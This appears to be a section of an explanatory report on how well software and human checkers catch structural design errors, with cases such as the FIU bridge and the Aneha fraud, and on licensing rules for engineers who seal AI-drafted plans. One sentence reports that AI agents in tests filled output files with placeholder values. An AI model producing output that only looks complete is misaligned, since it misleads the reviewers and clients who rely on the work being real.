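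The classification includes problems that a comparison of shapes can't find, but that doesn't mean the software can't detect two-thirds of conflicts. Many of the other issues began as an ordinary clash that turned out to be a symptom of something larger. The researchers also left out the many simple clashes that didn't need discussion in a meeting.

The simplest missed conflict involves an object that nobody modelled. On these projects, some electrical fixtures were missing from the models, so a clash check couldn't detect a duct running into one of them. Leite and colleagues found that moving to a more detailed model could take two to 11 times as much modelling time, so designers have good reason to leave out small items such as pipe hangers. The building can also differ from the model. On one project, crews had moved the duct openings in some wall panels, and the designers couldn't route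 the ducts until they knew where the openings were.

An opening can also hide a structural fault. Suppose a duct in the Austin office runs through a steel beam, and the team resolves the clash by adding a hole to the beam. The clash disappears from the list, but if nobody tells the structural engineer, the analysis program still treats the beam as solid.

If the beam is 18 inches deep and the hole is 10 inches high, 8 inches remain, or 44% of the depth. The loss matters most for shear, the force that tends to slide one part of the beam past the next. If the utilisation ratio for shear at that point was 0.50 before the hole, a crude estimate based only on the remaining depth raises it to 0.50 × 18/8, or about 1.13. By that estimate the beam now fails, even though the clash report shows fewer clashes.

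In one of the Canadian projects, the structural designers made a floor opening too small for a duct. If the models contain both the duct and the floor, the software will report that the duct cuts into the floor. But a filter trained to dismiss ducts that cross floors at right angles could discard the report, because the overlap resembles an intentional penetration.

Building parts can fit together and still have incompatible fire ratings. If the architect upgrades the wall around the office's file room from a one-hour to a two-hour rating, the duct may still have a fire damper that suits only the old wall. The damper, a shutter that closes during a fire, fills the same opening as before, so clash detection doesn't flag the mismatch.

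Changes in weight are just as easy to miss, because software that compares only shapes can't detect them. Suppose the structural engineer designs a roof beam for a 4,000-pound air-conditioning unit, and the mechanical engineer later chooses a 6,500-pound unit in a casing of the same size. If the beam's ratio was 0.85, including 0.40 from the original unit, the heavier unit raises that part to 0.65 and the total to 1.10.

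Software could catch both of these mismatches by comparing data instead of geometry. The specifications for the Vilnius models asked designers to record weights and fire resistance ratings, so some models should already contain one of the two values each check needs. For the air-conditioning unit, the other value is the weight that the structural engineer assumed. That weight may be recorded only as part of a total roof load in the analysis program, where a comparison of the building models won't find it.

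## How often do human checkers catch design errors?

After the software has run, a person must still read its reports and look for the faults it missed. The share of faults that person catches is hard to measure, because firms seldom plant errors in their own drawings and many missed errors never cause visible trouble. The evidence comes from surveys of failures, a few small experiments, simulations, and studies of attention in other fields. It doesn't provide a single detection rate for plan checking in general.

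### What surveys of failures show

Matousek and Schneider (1976) collected 800 cases of damage to structures in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*. According to the summary in *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007), planning and design accounted for 37% of the errors and construction for 35%. Most of the damage was modest, and in about half the cases it cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs at 1970s prices.

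Matousek and Schneider also judged whether anyone could have caught the errors in time. According to Schneider's later textbook summary, the next person in the process could have found about a third of them by reading the documents carefully. Additional checks could have found a little over half, and no reasonable check would have stopped the remaining errors, roughly one in eight.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the investigators already knew what had gone wrong and where. The sample also contains only errors that got past whatever checks took place. If a firm's checkers catch 95 errors out of 100, a survey of failures can include only the other five, so it can't show how well the firm checks. Frühwald and colleagues add that the people involved often have strong reasons to conceal the facts.

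The surveys are more useful for deciding what kind of check is worth doing. Among 295 cases that began in planning and design, 34% involved errors of concept, 34% errors in structural analysis and 19% errors in drawings and specifications. In a separate investigation, which Frühwald and colleagues also reprint, Walker attributed 36% of failures to a poor grasp of the loads or of how the structure would behave, and only 7% to serious mistakes in calculations and drawings. A checker who only repeats the designer's arithmetic would therefore miss most of the errors that end in failure. The file room in the Austin office, where the sums were correct but the floor load was wrong, is a typical case.

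*Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (STRUCTURE magazine, 2006), a smaller source that covers near misses as well as failures, reports interviews in which 35 structural engineers described 87 problems. Fourteen of these (16%) were found only in the field. In 39 cases, the engineer had found someone else's mistake or someone else had found the engineer's. The engineers could describe only errors that somebody had found, and the article suggests that people avoid sharing their own mistakes, so the remaining 84% can't be taken as the share of all errors that office checks catch.

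### Experiments with planted errors

Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers, two Australian engineers, did the main experiments on structural checking in the 1980s. For *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking*, they planted several errors in wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and asked practising structural engineers to check the calculations. They then compared detection with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. The mathematical models of checking then in use were too simple to fit the results.

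Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, extended this to three kinds of check. They studied self-checking by reassessing engineering students' examination answers, and studied independent detailed checks and quick overview checks by surveying practising engineers. In their proposed models, detection depends on the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. They described their data as limited and their results as preliminary in the abstract.

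If detection varies with the size of the error, one overall rate can hide large differences in how often checkers catch big and small errors. An engineer who expects a beam about 18 inches deep will probably notice a design that calls for 60 inches, but could easily accept 16 inches when the correct depth is 18.

Individual checkers also differed widely in how many errors they found at loss-prevention seminars described by Tawresey (2007). Participants searched a set of structural drawings for errors, first unaided and then with a checklist. Tawresey offers the exercise as evidence for checklists, although any improvement would come partly from looking at the drawings a second time.

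In *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey asked engineers to improve a design using a simulation, without telling them that the simulation contained a deliberate mistake. Of the 27 engineers who changed one factor at a time, 14 identified the mistake when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Only one of the 27 who followed an efficient test plan that changed several factors at once did so. Knowledge of the subject also helped, but it had a smaller effect than the test method.

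An engineer who changes only the span of a beam has some idea of how much the bending should increase, and will notice if it doesn't. When an optimiser changes the span, section and spacing together, the engineer has no such expectation. A reviewer of an AI-drafted structure can recover some of that expectation by rerunning the analysis with one input changed.

Extra checkers help less than simple arithmetic suggests. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, argues that spreadsheet researchers should learn from other fields' measurements of how often people make mistakes and how often they find them. In Panko's 1999 experiment, students working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. If the students in each group had missed errors independently, the groups would have missed only 0.37³, or about 5%, but they missed 17%. This is probably partly because an error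 that one person finds hard to see is usually hard for the next person too.

### Simulating a design office

A design contains many small steps, so even a low error rate per step can make an error somewhere in the design likely. Ren (2024) traces the research on these errors in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, starting with Melchers's survey, in which 423 engineering students looked up tables, did calculations and ranked numbers. Stewart later studied 25 small design tasks and found an average error rate of 1.63%. At that rate, a design with 50 such steps has a 56% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent.

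*Error control in member design* simulated the design of a rafter in a steel portal frame, with and without checks. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate structural failures due to human error. Checks with an "efficiency" between 0.6 and 0.9 did most to improve reliability. The efficiency is a setting in the model, so this range doesn't show that engineers catch 60% to 90% of errors. Where a check falls in the range makes a large difference, because two independent checks leave 16% of errors if each removes 60%, but only 1% if each removes 90%.

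de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete office building's beams. Without checks, 78% of the designs had the correct amount of steel in the top of the beam. This rose to 85% when designers checked their own work and to 89% when a superior checked it as well. The self-check therefore corrected about a third of the faulty designs, and the superior corrected about a quarter of those that remained.

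Failures fell much further than errors did, as the simulated failure probabilities show.

| Designer and check | Frame failures per 1,000 | Single-beam failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, self-check only | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Experienced, plus superior | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Inexperienced, self-check only | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Inexperienced, plus superior | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The superior's check cut failures to between a third and a fifth of the number without it, while the designer's experience made little difference. De Haan and colleagues warn that only the comparisons are usable, because the underlying error probabilities are subjective. They also chose a fairly simple design, and experience may matter less for such a design than it usually does.

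Much of the result comes from how the model represents checking. The simulated checker sends a design back if the answer falls outside a range that seems realistic, which removes nearly all of the worst errors but leaves the moderate ones. Real superiors probably do something similar. The beam under the Austin file room would pass this kind of check because its calculated ratio of 0.75 looks realistic.

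These rates apply poorly to a modern office, where software now does most of the arithmetic and table look-ups that the students did by hand. The engineer mostly chooses inputs and describes the structure, which are also the steps where language models make mistakes.

### Why people overlook faults

Some of the reasons lie in human attention, and psychologists have measured them more precisely than engineers have measured plan checking.

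Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, roughly as an airport screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest rate, they gave up on an image sooner because they had learned that there was usually no tool in it.

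If the same thing happens in plan checking, checkers will miss a larger share of faults as drafting improves. Suppose a drawing set has 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty, and the checker misses 16% of the faults, so 16 get through. If a better drafting tool reduces the faults to 10 and the checker's miss rate rises to 30%, only three get through. The building is safer, but the checker is nearly twice as likely to miss each fault, so an engineer who assumes the old miss rate will overestimate the share of faults the checker catches.

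The effect may be weaker for engineers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that when searchers could correct their last answer, the rise in misses mostly disappeared in a simple version of the task, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in more realistic baggage images. A plan checker spends minutes on a sheet and can go back to it, but the search is harder because a missing emergency light has no shape to look for.

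Time on the task also matters. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. The comparison is loose for engineers checking structural calculations, because they set their own pace and their work is more interesting. It is much closer for a coordinator in the fourth hour of reviewing a list of 5,000 clashes, most of them false alarms.

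Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave some students a computer aid that announced events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

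Professional training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones did so 80% and 20% of the time. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had taken AI training worked on six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors.

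AI can also help people find more. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, about 106,000 women had breast screening with either AI support or the usual two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious spots and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They also did 44% less reading, and false positives hardly rose.

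The results are compatible. In the Swedish trial, the software had a known level of accuracy and directed attention to the riskiest images, while in the other experiments the researchers deliberately gave wrong advice, much more often than a good system would. The Swedish software also didn't produce the images it checked. An engineer who reviews an AI's draft starts from an answer that may already be wrong, which is closer to the situation of Dratsch's radiologists. None of these experiments had licensed engineers check AI-drafted plans, so the size of the effect there is still a guess.

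### The bridge at Florida International University

An independent peer review, in which a qualified engineer who had no part in the design checks it, should avoid several of these problems. The pedestrian bridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami had such a review. On March 15, 2018, its unfinished 174-foot main span fell onto a road where cars were stopped beneath it, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the failure in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019).

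The span was a concrete truss, with a deck and a canopy joined by a single line of diagonal and vertical members. At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees and pushed outwards along it. Steel reinforcement in the joint had to keep the diagonal from sliding. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, miscalculated both the load on the joint and the joint's capacity, and NTSB found that these errors were the probable cause of the collapse.

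Florida's transportation department required a separate firm to verify the design with different software and its own methods. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had not included an outside review in its price. After the department objected, FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger offered a very thorough review for $110,000, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger pointed out that a lower fee might mean less effort, but within a day it agreed to do the same scope of work for $61,000, and it cut the time from ten weeks to seven.

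The reviewer then built an independent computer model, as the rules required. It represented the finished bridge as a single structure and gave the forces in the members, but didn't cover the joints or the stages of construction. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it had not been agreed with the designer. According to the NTSB, the original bid had included the joints, and nobody revised the contract to remove them.

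Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they complied with state and federal requirements. Nobody could tell from the letters that the review had skipped the joints. The state department could have noticed other warning signs. It let FIGG submit the 90% plans for the superstructure without the peer review documents. In 2013, it had also rejected Louis Berger's application to work on complex concrete bridges because the firm's engineers lacked the required experience, but the department's website listed the firm as qualified because of a technical error.

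The review missed the error mostly because it didn't examine that part of the bridge, so even a careful engineer would not have found it. The state manual called for a comprehensive review but didn't specifically require a check of every joint. The investigators concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse, and recommended adding it.

Engineers had a second chance to catch the error during construction, when cracks appeared at the joint in February. The cracks grew quickly after the span was moved into place on March 10, becoming more than 40 times wider than engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods inside member 11. Because it regarded this as a return to an earlier condition, it did not consider it a design change. No independent engineer reviewed the plan.

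Tightening the rods squeezed the joint together but also pushed the diagonal along the deck. At the diagonal's 32-degree angle, the harmful push was about 1.6 times the helpful squeeze. The span collapsed during this work. The NTSB found that the retightening was a design change that an independent engineer should have reviewed and a licensed engineer should have sealed beforehand. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a later committee commentary on these findings, stresses the need to define everyone's role when the designer and builder work as one team.

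### Falsified calculations in Japan

Unlike the reviewers in Miami, who faced an honest mistake, reviewers in Japan passed calculations that a designer had faked. On November 17, 2005, the construction ministry announced that the office of Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who did structural design, had fabricated earthquake-resistance data for 20 condominium blocks and a hotel. The Japan Times reported that the ministry learned of the fabrication from a certification agency that admitted it had failed to detect it.

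By mid-December, officials believed that Aneha had worked on 208 buildings and had faked data for at least 71, according to Dawn's *Quake-proofing scam outrages Japan* (2005). Los Angeles Times' *Japan’s quake standards fall victim to greed* reports that a second designer in Hokkaido also admitted faking data, in a case involving 33 buildings. The Japan Times Weekly's *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed* (2008) reports that Aneha received a five-year prison sentence. The court convicted him of falsifying data for six buildings and of lying to parliament.

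According to Japanese press accounts, Aneha ran the analysis program with earthquake forces well below the legal level and combined the favourable results with pages from a proper run. Anyone who compared the loads at the front of the document with the results at the back, or who reran the program, could have found the mismatch. But the calculations for a ten-storey building can run to 300 pages, and one certification official said in The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005) that nobody could check so much material in full. An official at eHomes, one of the agencies that missed the fakes, said that the falsification was skilful and escaped the normal screening.

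Commercial pressure may have contributed. Japan had allowed private agencies to certify designs since 1999. An editorial in The Japan Times Weekly argued that some agencies put profit before safety, and that some local governments competing with them had lost the expertise to inspect designs. If reviewers missed at least 71 fabricated designs, many reviewers probably checked that the documents were complete and plausible but did not check the calculations.

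In Jiang and colleagues' tests, some AI agents filled output files with placeholder values. A reviewer who only reads through such a file is in the same position as the staff at eHomes.

The ministry first had to find out how widespread the problem was. NILIM, a government research institute, advised it on sample surveys, judging whether buildings were safe to occupy, and preventing a recurrence. From June 2007, stricter rules required each application to name the responsible architect and go through a peer review, according to Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry*. For larger buildings, a second body had to examine the structural calculations. Permits stalled because designers and reviewers weren't ready, and housing starts in September 2007 were about 44% lower than a year earlier.

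Much of that delay came from a hurried start and faded as people learned the new rules. Still, reviewing every large building thoroughly takes many more hours from qualified engineers, and Japan hadn't trained enough of them.

### Independent checks in Germany and Britain

In Europe, the strictness of a design check depends on the consequences of failure. Ren describes the three levels of checking in the Eurocode, the common European structural standard: self-checking, checking by another person under normal supervision, and checking by a third party.

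Germany has the most developed form of the third-party check. A *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, is an experienced structural engineer whom a state has recognised after examining their qualifications. The building authority often appoints the checking engineer, though in some states the owner does. The checking engineer must not have worked on the design, usually does comparison calculations as well as reading the designer's, and often inspects the structure on site. Simple buildings are generally exempt.

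State rules set the fee, based largely on the structure's value and difficulty, so a checking engineer can't win a job by offering to do it for 45% less, as Louis Berger did in Miami. The authority, not the designer, appoints the checking engineer.

Britain's best-known system of independent checking applies to highway structures. It grew out of several collapses of steel box-girder bridges, including one at Milford Haven that killed four workers in 1970. The most complex structures need a Category 3 check by engineers from a separate organisation. They do their own analysis from the drawings and agreed design criteria, without seeing the designer's calculations. This guards against starting from someone else's answer and looking for reasons to accept it, a mistake that occurs in both automation bias and ordinary checking. The checkers would still repeat an error in the agreed criteria, such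 as a wrong load.

There is little evidence that these checking systems reduce failures. Countries with strict checks also differ from others in training, building methods and how they record failures, so comparing their collapse rates would prove little. Checking engineers can list the errors they have found, but it is hard to say how many would have led to a failure.

Individual collapses offer some support. In 2006 the roof of an ice rink at Bad Reichenhall in Bavaria collapsed under snow and killed 15 people. Frühwald and colleagues blame several factors, including a glue that couldn't withstand damp, frequent leaks and errors in the structural calculations. Investigators found no sign that a checking engineer had approved the calculations. A proper check might have caught the calculation errors, though perhaps not the glue or the leaks. The case also shows that a public building can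 go without an independent check even in a country that has required one for decades.

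## What do licensing rules demand of an engineer who seals AI-drafted work?

American licensing rules require the engineer who seals a design to have been in responsible charge of it, meaning in control of the engineering decisions, before the seal goes on, whereas a German checking engineer must have had no part in the design. Legislatures and licensing boards wrote most of the American rules with junior staff and outside firms in mind, and the boards are now applying them to software.

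### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a widely cited ruling on this duty, the Missouri Court of Appeals decided whether the structural engineers of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City should lose their licences. Two suspended walkways in the hotel had fallen into a crowded lobby on July 17, 1981, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum was president of the engineering firm, G.C.E., and his seal was on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, was the project engineer.

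The walkways hung one above the other, at the fourth and second floors. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, and each walkway had its own connections to the rods. If W is the load that one walkway puts on one rod, each connection carried W, and each rod carried 2W above the fourth floor.

Havens, the steel fabricator, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and another to hang the lower walkway from it. The top rods would still carry 2W, but the fourth-floor connections would carry both walkways, so their load would double from W to 2W. It is as if two climbers were holding the same rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight as before, but the upper climber's grip would have to hold twice as much.

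The connections were too weak even before the change. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, blamed both the inadequate original connection and the new rod arrangement. According to the Bureau's figures, given in a footnote to the court's opinion, the original connection had 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required (a utilisation ratio of about 1.67), and the one in the finished building had 31% (about 3.2).

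Duncan approved the change without doing the calculations needed to show it was safe, and told the architect it was sound. When a technician checking the fabricator's drawings asked him about it, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

Duncan's drawings had also misled the fabricator, Havens. Duncan meant Havens to design the connections, but the drawings looked as if G.C.E. had already designed them, and they left out loads that Havens would have needed. Each firm treated the connection as the other's work. A connection could also go undesigned if a drafting tool draws it without calculating it and the engineer takes the detailed drawing for a finished design.

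### Why delegation was no defence

Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. The engineers appealed, arguing that fabricators customarily design connections like these. Gillum had testified that he couldn't accept responsibility for the work of people he had no authority to direct.

The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this, mainly because of the wording of the state's statute, which made an engineer who sealed any plan responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none, and a custom could not override the statute. The statute also exempted a fabricator's employees from licensing, but the court found it inconceivable that the legislature meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for engineering decisions made by unlicensed people.

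That last point applies easily to AI, since a drafting tool has no licence to lose. The rule about the whole project may not apply in other states. In Texas, for example, several licensees can seal the same document, each noting the part they controlled.

The court called the duty non-delegable, but the engineer who seals the work doesn't have to do every check personally. The commission that heard the evidence faulted Gillum because he had neither reviewed the connection drawing nor made sure that someone else had. A principal can assign the checking to a colleague but remains responsible if the colleague doesn't do it.

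The finding against both men was gross negligence, which the commission defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", so an ordinary slip would not qualify. The court considered their conduct as a whole, including after the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner asked them to recheck all the atrium steel. They checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

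Discipline did not depend on the collapse either. The drawings specified ordinary steel for the rods instead of high-strength steel, and the engineers pointed out that the rods had not failed. The court answered that they had breached their duty by the time the design went into the building with their approval. Even high-strength rods would have fallen short of the code. Structure magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* gives an allowable load of 20.9 kips for the rods as specified and 34.9 for high-strength steel, against the 40.7 the code required. By the court's reasoning, a board could discipline an engineer over a carelessly checked AI draft before anyone is hurt.

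Engineers disagreed about how much blame came with the seal. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers recommended expelling the engineer who had sealed the drawings (ASCE, 2007). The society's board instead suspended his membership for three years, deciding that he was "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent.

### Sealing plans that someone else has finished

*Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008), which the Supreme Court of Missouri decided twenty years after *Duncan*, involved a situation closer to reviewing a finished AI draft. An architect had drawn plans for a warehouse and office, then refused to seal them until the client paid another $17,000. The client hired Bird, an engineer who had not supervised the architect, to finish the job. Bird reviewed the plans, did structural and stormwater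 calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. The board suspended him for three years, although nobody claimed that the plans were substandard.

The court overturned the suspension. The statute covered documents "prepared" by the engineer, and the court held that an engineer can prepare a document without drafting it. Bird had prepared the plans by reviewing them thoroughly, modifying them and taking responsibility for the result. Nothing in the record suggested that he had failed to do any necessary recalculations.

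This ruling concerns the work of another licensee, so an engineer with a finished AI draft may not be able to rely on it. The court kept the rule that an engineer may seal an unlicensed subordinate's work only after directly supervising it. Software is neither a licensee nor a subordinate in the ordinary sense, so a court would have to decide which it more closely resembles. It seems closer to a subordinate, because the court said supervision is meant to hold unlicensed people's drafting to professional standards.

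A footnote in the opinion quotes a rule that Missouri's board adopted in 2003 for engineers who take over from a licensee who has become unavailable. The successor has to build a complete design file, with calculations and code research, but doesn't have to redraw the sheets. The rule doesn't cover AI drafts, but it offers a practical way to take one over. The engineer would keep the drawings and redo the engineering behind them, which could use up most of the time the AI had saved.

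### An ethics case about AI-made plans

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered AI drafts in an opinion from its Board of Ethical Review, which applies the society's code of ethics to particular sets of facts. The board's opinions are not law. In case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer must prepare a report on a groundwater contaminant for a client, as well as plans and specifications for modifying groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer uses AI for both.

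The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The engineer gives the plans only a cursory review and makes some adjustments for the site. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and leave out safety features that local regulations require.

The review board concluded that the engineer acted unethically, because the engineer sealed the plans and handed them to the client without having stayed in responsible charge of what the AI produced. It did not consider using AI to draft the plans unethical in itself. The board said AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It compared directing an AI to directing an intern, in that the engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept a solution only after understanding it.

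The board approved of how the report was checked but found two faults. The engineer had uploaded the client's information to an open AI service without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public, and had left out necessary technical citations.

This opinion draws on two older ones. In case 90-6, the board decided that engineers could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design if they, or others under their direction and control, had prepared them. It already worried that such systems could become a "crutch or substitute for judgement". In case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose makers promised that users could design a highway by pointing and clicking. The board found it unethical for the engineer to then offer services in a field where the engineer had no experience. The engineer in case 24-2 was competent in the field, so the problem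 was the amount of checking.

The board's reasoning about responsible charge isn't fully consistent, however. NSPE's definition requires active engagement "from conception to completion", so reviewing a finished design isn't enough if the engineer took no part in it. Yet the board relied on the engineer's thorough review afterwards to find that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control. The engineer's prompts and data may have counted as taking part, but the engineer also supplied the data for the plans and adjusted the result, so the clearest difference between the two jobs is how carefully the engineer checked them.

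The board is also inconsistent on disclosure. It writes in its discussion that AI shaped the documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed it, under the code's clause on giving credit. But it concludes that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only encourages them to consider doing so. An engineer who wants to follow the opinion should therefore first check whether the contract requires disclosure. Telling the client anyway takes little effort, and this client had already noticed that the report seemed to have two authors.

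### What the boards ask for

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. The statement is not binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to the state's licensees in January with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which says that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

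The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July of that year. They are also guidance, but they build on a binding rule, 21 NCAC 56.0701. According to training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transportation department, the rule requires the licensee to have direct control over the work and full professional knowledge of it, to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and to have authority to change or reject the work throughout its development. Until May 2024, a licensee could be in responsible charge only of an employee's work (Eben, *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*). The amended rule depends less on who drafted the work, which makes it easier to apply to software.

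Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, writes in the newsletter article *Regulation in the AI Era* that under state law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work, so AI can assist but not replace the engineer's judgement. The same newsletter invites licensees to suggest professional standards for the board's rules. The article is commentary, but the law it describes and the board's general responsibility rules are binding. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Rule 61G15-30.001. Purpose*, the board may treat an unjustified departure from those rules as a violation.

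The most detailed text is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, whose board approved it in May. Failing to follow the guideline "could lead to discipline", and the committee that handles complaints will consider whether the engineer met the guideline's expectations.

For architects, the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) adopted a policy statement on AI after a workshop with 150 board members in June 2024. Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reprints it. NCARB opposes limits on useful technology and doesn't want to judge particular tools, but it says any regulation of AI must keep the architect in "responsible control", the architects' term.

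| Text | Status | Checking | Records and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES statement | Not binding | Independent checks before anyone uses the output | Document methods, data sources and assumptions |
| North Carolina guidelines | Guidance on a binding rule | Review during and after drafting, and ability to reproduce the output without AI | Keep inputs, outputs, calculations and validation records |
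| Florida newsletter | Commentary on binding law | Oversight by an engineer in responsible charge | Nothing specific to AI |
| Newfoundland and Labrador guideline | Guideline that can lead to discipline | Tests on problems with known answers, and independent verification of the output | Keep auditable records, and disclose AI use that materially influences the work |
| NCARB statement | Not binding | Services that meet the standard of care | Still to be decided |

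The checking clauses leave some room for interpretation because NCEES doesn't define an independent check. For the beam under the Austin file room, an engineer could recalculate from the stated office load or go back to the owner's brief. Both checks are arguably independent of the AI, but the first reuses the load that the AI got wrong.

North Carolina's clause is stricter but still ambiguous. The licensee must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". For a floor beam, an engineer could do this by hand or with ordinary analysis software. An optimiser's result is harder to reproduce, because the program may have tried thousands of combinations of member sizes. The engineer could confirm that the chosen frame is safe without being able to arrive at it independently. Because the clause concerns ability, an engineer who could recalculate all 300 beams in a building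 might also meet it without recalculating any, although the guidelines separately tell licensees to review and validate AI outputs regularly.

PEGNL tells engineers to test the tool itself by trying it on problems with known answers, varying the inputs and looking for the conditions in which it fails. This is good advice for a program that always gives the same answer, but such tests are weaker evidence about a language model that may succeed on one run and fail on the next. PEGNL recognises that full verification may not be practical for most such tools and asks for closer human review instead. Engineers must verify each output "using traditional methods or professional judgment", and the word "or" could let a confident engineer skip the calculation. For high-risk work such as structural design, however, firms and engineers must add safeguards. PEGNL suggests manual checks, redundancy and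 mandatory professional approval.

Binding law has changed little. NCEES urged its member boards to write their own rules on AI, but the bills on their agendas in 2026 mostly dealt with related subjects. The September agenda of California's engineering board (BPELSG, 2026) included two AI-related bills, one about utility infrastructure and the other about automated decisions by state agencies. New Hampshire's SB 640, which PRIA's *NH SB640* lists as introduced, would deal more directly with the use of AI in services that require a professional licence. Florida passed a law in 2026, but it concerns people who practise engineering without a licence. Fines rise to $10,000 for a second violation and $25,000 for a fifth, according to the Florida Engineering Society's *Bill Cracking Down on Unlicensed Engineering Activity in Florida Becomes Law* (2026).

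### Can an engineer only review the finished design?

Suppose the owner of the Austin office uses an AI service to produce a full structural design, then pays a competent, careful engineer to check and seal it. The engineer finds the file room error, corrects it and recalculates the frame. The drawings may be as safe as any other engineer's, but whether the engineer may seal them depends on the wording of the licensing rules.

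Under NSPE's definition, the answer is no, because the engineer took no part in developing the design. The answer is the same under North Carolina's rule, which requires the licensee to have had control while the work was in progress. Under the state's guidelines, the licensee should also control the data that goes into the AI, and here the owner entered it. The Texas seal rule leads to the same answer because the engineer must have performed or directly supervised the work. The engineer could argue that correcting and recalculating the frame amounted to performing the work, much as Bird did in Missouri, but would be relying on another state's ruling about another licensee's plans.

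The NCEES statement is easier to satisfy. An engineer who does independent checks, understands the tool's limits and documents the basis of the design seems to meet most of its clauses. But it also calls for licensees to oversee "all critical processes", which is hard to do for an engineer who became involved only after the design was drafted. The statement also doesn't override a state's own rule on responsible charge.

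PEGNL puts most weight on its verification requirements, and a thorough late review might satisfy those. But it also requires engineers to study a tool's documentation and limitations before using it, and it lists letting unqualified operators run AI tools in place of professional oversight as an inappropriate use. An owner who generates a structural frame without an engineer comes close to that. In Florida's newsletter, Raybon asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm has produced, but doesn't settle the question. NCARB planned to reassess whether its idea of responsible control suits AI.

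The stricter texts would allow a different way of working, in which the engineer enters the loads from the brief, chooses the structural system, and makes the software stop for approval after the framing layout and again after the member sizes. An engineer who has to enter a floor load for each room is also much more likely to notice the file room than one who reads the number 50 on page 80 of a calculation.

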